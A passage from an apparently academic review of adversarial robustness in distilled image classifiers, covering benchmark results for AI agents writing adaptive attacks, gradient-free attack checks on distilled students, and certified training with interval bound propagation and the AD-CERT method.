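Many failures had little to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. But the agent also never found the right way around a defence's obfuscated gradients, which is the main task in an adaptive attack. Giving it a published attack on the same defence did not help much.

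In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations, up from 21% for the best model in March. Several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. Agents have since become much more capable, so these rates probably understate what they can do now. In *Claudini*, agents with access to more than 30 earlier attacks on language models devised stronger ones.

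Agents also cast some doubt on the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack runs the same procedure on every network, while an agent can read a defence's code and write an attack specific to that defence.

The benchmark's measure of success is too coarse for adversarial distillation, though. The SAAD student with the strongest teacher has 84.27% clean accuracy and 50.34% accuracy under AutoAttack. An agent would have to push its accuracy under attack below 42.1% to count as successful. An attack that lowered the AutoAttack figure by five points would fail, even though it would remove more than the student's lead over the TRADES baseline.

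### Distilled students under other attacks

The robustness reported for ARD, RSLAD, AdaAD and SAAD students was measured with general attacks such as PGD and AutoAttack. Because these students use no preprocessing or randomness, an attack fitted to them would have little to bypass and would have to exploit side effects of their training.

AdaAD trains the student to match the teacher's output on attacked images, even when those images also fool the teacher. An attacker with access to the teacher could look for images that fool it and use them as starting points against the student. If overfitted students respond strongly to noise from particular training images, as Lee and Chung's theory predicts, an attacker who has those images could try adding the same noise. On CIFAR-100, an attack could also target all 99 wrong classes, while AutoAttack targets nine. These attacks may not lower accuracy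 by much.

Lee and Chung provide indirect evidence from gradient-free attacks on ResNet-18 students of the Gowal teacher. They used Square Attack, SPSA and RayS, which uses only the predicted class. They limited RayS and SPSA to 40,000 queries each and Square Attack to 5,000.

| Student | AutoAttack | RayS | Square Attack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.79% | 46.42% | 49.57% | 51.26% |
| RSLAD | 40.57% | 48.21% | 50.89% | 52.93% |
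| AdaAD | 43.27% | 48.68% | 52.08% | 53.44% |
| IGDM | 44.76% | 49.67% | 52.01% | 53.83% |
| SAAD | 50.35% | 55.47% | 58.61% | 60.00% |

If the students masked their gradients, a gradient-free attack might have beaten AutoAttack, as Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on the front-end networks, but none did. Square Attack's failure to beat AutoAttack is weak evidence, because AutoAttack includes it and can hardly be weaker. RayS and SPSA are independent checks, and both left every student at least 4.9 points more accurate than AutoAttack did.

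The table also supports SAAD's advantage over IGDM, which was 5.6 points under AutoAttack and 5.8 to 6.6 points under the three gradient-free attacks. If the lead came from masking, it would probably have shrunk under attacks that ignore gradients. The check makes serious masking unlikely but can't rule out a small amount, because average accuracies don't show whether there are individual images on which only a gradient-free attack succeeds.

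Distillation on clean images, which Goldblum and colleagues had tested only with PGD, did much worse in a new test. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried it with AutoAttack, again leaving the correct labels out of the loss. Teacher and student were both seven-layer convolutional networks:

| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, limit 2/255 | AutoAttack, limit 8/255 |
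|---|---|---|
| Teacher (PGD adversarial training) | 72.41% | 42.48% |
| Student, clean images only | 30.72% | 0.52% |
| Student, attacked images, teacher's soft labels | 73.62% | 41.64% |
| Student, RSLAD | 73.32% | 42.38% |

At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the student trained on clean images lost almost all of its teacher's robustness. The 38.21% robust accuracy that Goldblum and colleagues measured for MobileNetV2 therefore looks doubtful, although they used a different architecture and a temperature of 30 instead of 1. The other students roughly matched the teacher but did not clearly improve on it.

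### How to prove that no attack works

Certified methods use a program called a verifier to look for a proof of robustness. For an image x with correct label y, the verifier must show that

$$z_y(x') - z_i(x') > 0$$

for every wrong class i and every permitted image x′, where the z are logits. The share of test images that pass is the certified accuracy. No attack within the same threat model can push accuracy below it, whatever the attacker knows. The guarantee does not extend to larger changes or to other kinds, such as rotations.

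Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a simple way to find such a proof. It replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The image is certified if the correct logit's lowest value exceeds the highest value of every other logit.

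The ranges are often too wide because IBP ignores how the values of different units are related. If two units both equal a, and a can lie anywhere in an interval of width 0.2, their difference is always zero, but IBP gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Stronger verifiers use tighter bounds and split difficult cases into smaller ones, which can take a very long time.

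This is why adversarially trained networks are hard to certify. Melis and colleagues could not certify their teachers on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, though the teachers may well be robust on many of them.

### Distillation in certified training

Certified training produces networks for which proofs are easier to find. PGD underestimates the worst-case loss, because it may miss the best attack, while IBP overestimates it. Training on the IBP loss alone makes a network easy to verify but lowers its clean accuracy, so recent methods combine the two. The method of Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT, puts a distillation term in place of the PGD loss:

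$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\right) + \alpha L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

Here T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, x′ is an image attacked with PGD, and α sets the weight of the IBP loss. The first term is the ARD loss at temperature 1, without the part that uses correct labels. The second is cross-entropy computed from the worst logit gaps that IBP allows. The teacher affects only the first term and is not used in the proof, so a poor teacher can reduce certified accuracy but cannot invalidate a certificate.

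Melis and colleagues suggest that soft labels help because they set a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes 60% and 10%, the student matches that ratio when its logits for the two classes differ by log 6, about 1.8. With only the correct label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the logits apart.

The table compares certified accuracies for ordinary ReLU networks. CC-DIST is an earlier certified method in which the student copies a robust teacher's internal features.

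| Dataset and limit | Best without a teacher | CC-DIST | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.52% | – | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.95% | – | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.41% | 64.60% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.41% | 35.52% | 35.84% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 27.73% | 27.88% | 28.19% |

AD-CERT comes first in every row, but the MNIST gains amount to one and three test images. On the other datasets it beats the best method without a teacher by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Such margins are fragile, as a second set of AD-CERT results gave 35.60% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and, with one setting left untuned, 27.68% on Tiny-ImageNet, slightly below the best method without a teacher. Architecture can matter much more. SortNet, a specialised network without ReLU activations, reached 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

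In that second comparison, which used the same teacher and training setup for all methods, AD-CERT beat CC-DIST by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Most of that lead comes from CC-DIST scoring only 59.80% there, below its published 64.60%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning or a different teacher might close the gap.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the AD-CERT student has a certified accuracy of 35.84% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 36.69%, so no adaptive attack can lower the AutoAttack figure by more than 0.85 points. The teacher scores higher under AutoAttack, at 41.99%, but has almost no certified accuracy. The guarantee also lowers clean accuracy by nearly twenty points, from 73.55% for the teacher to 53.69% for the student.
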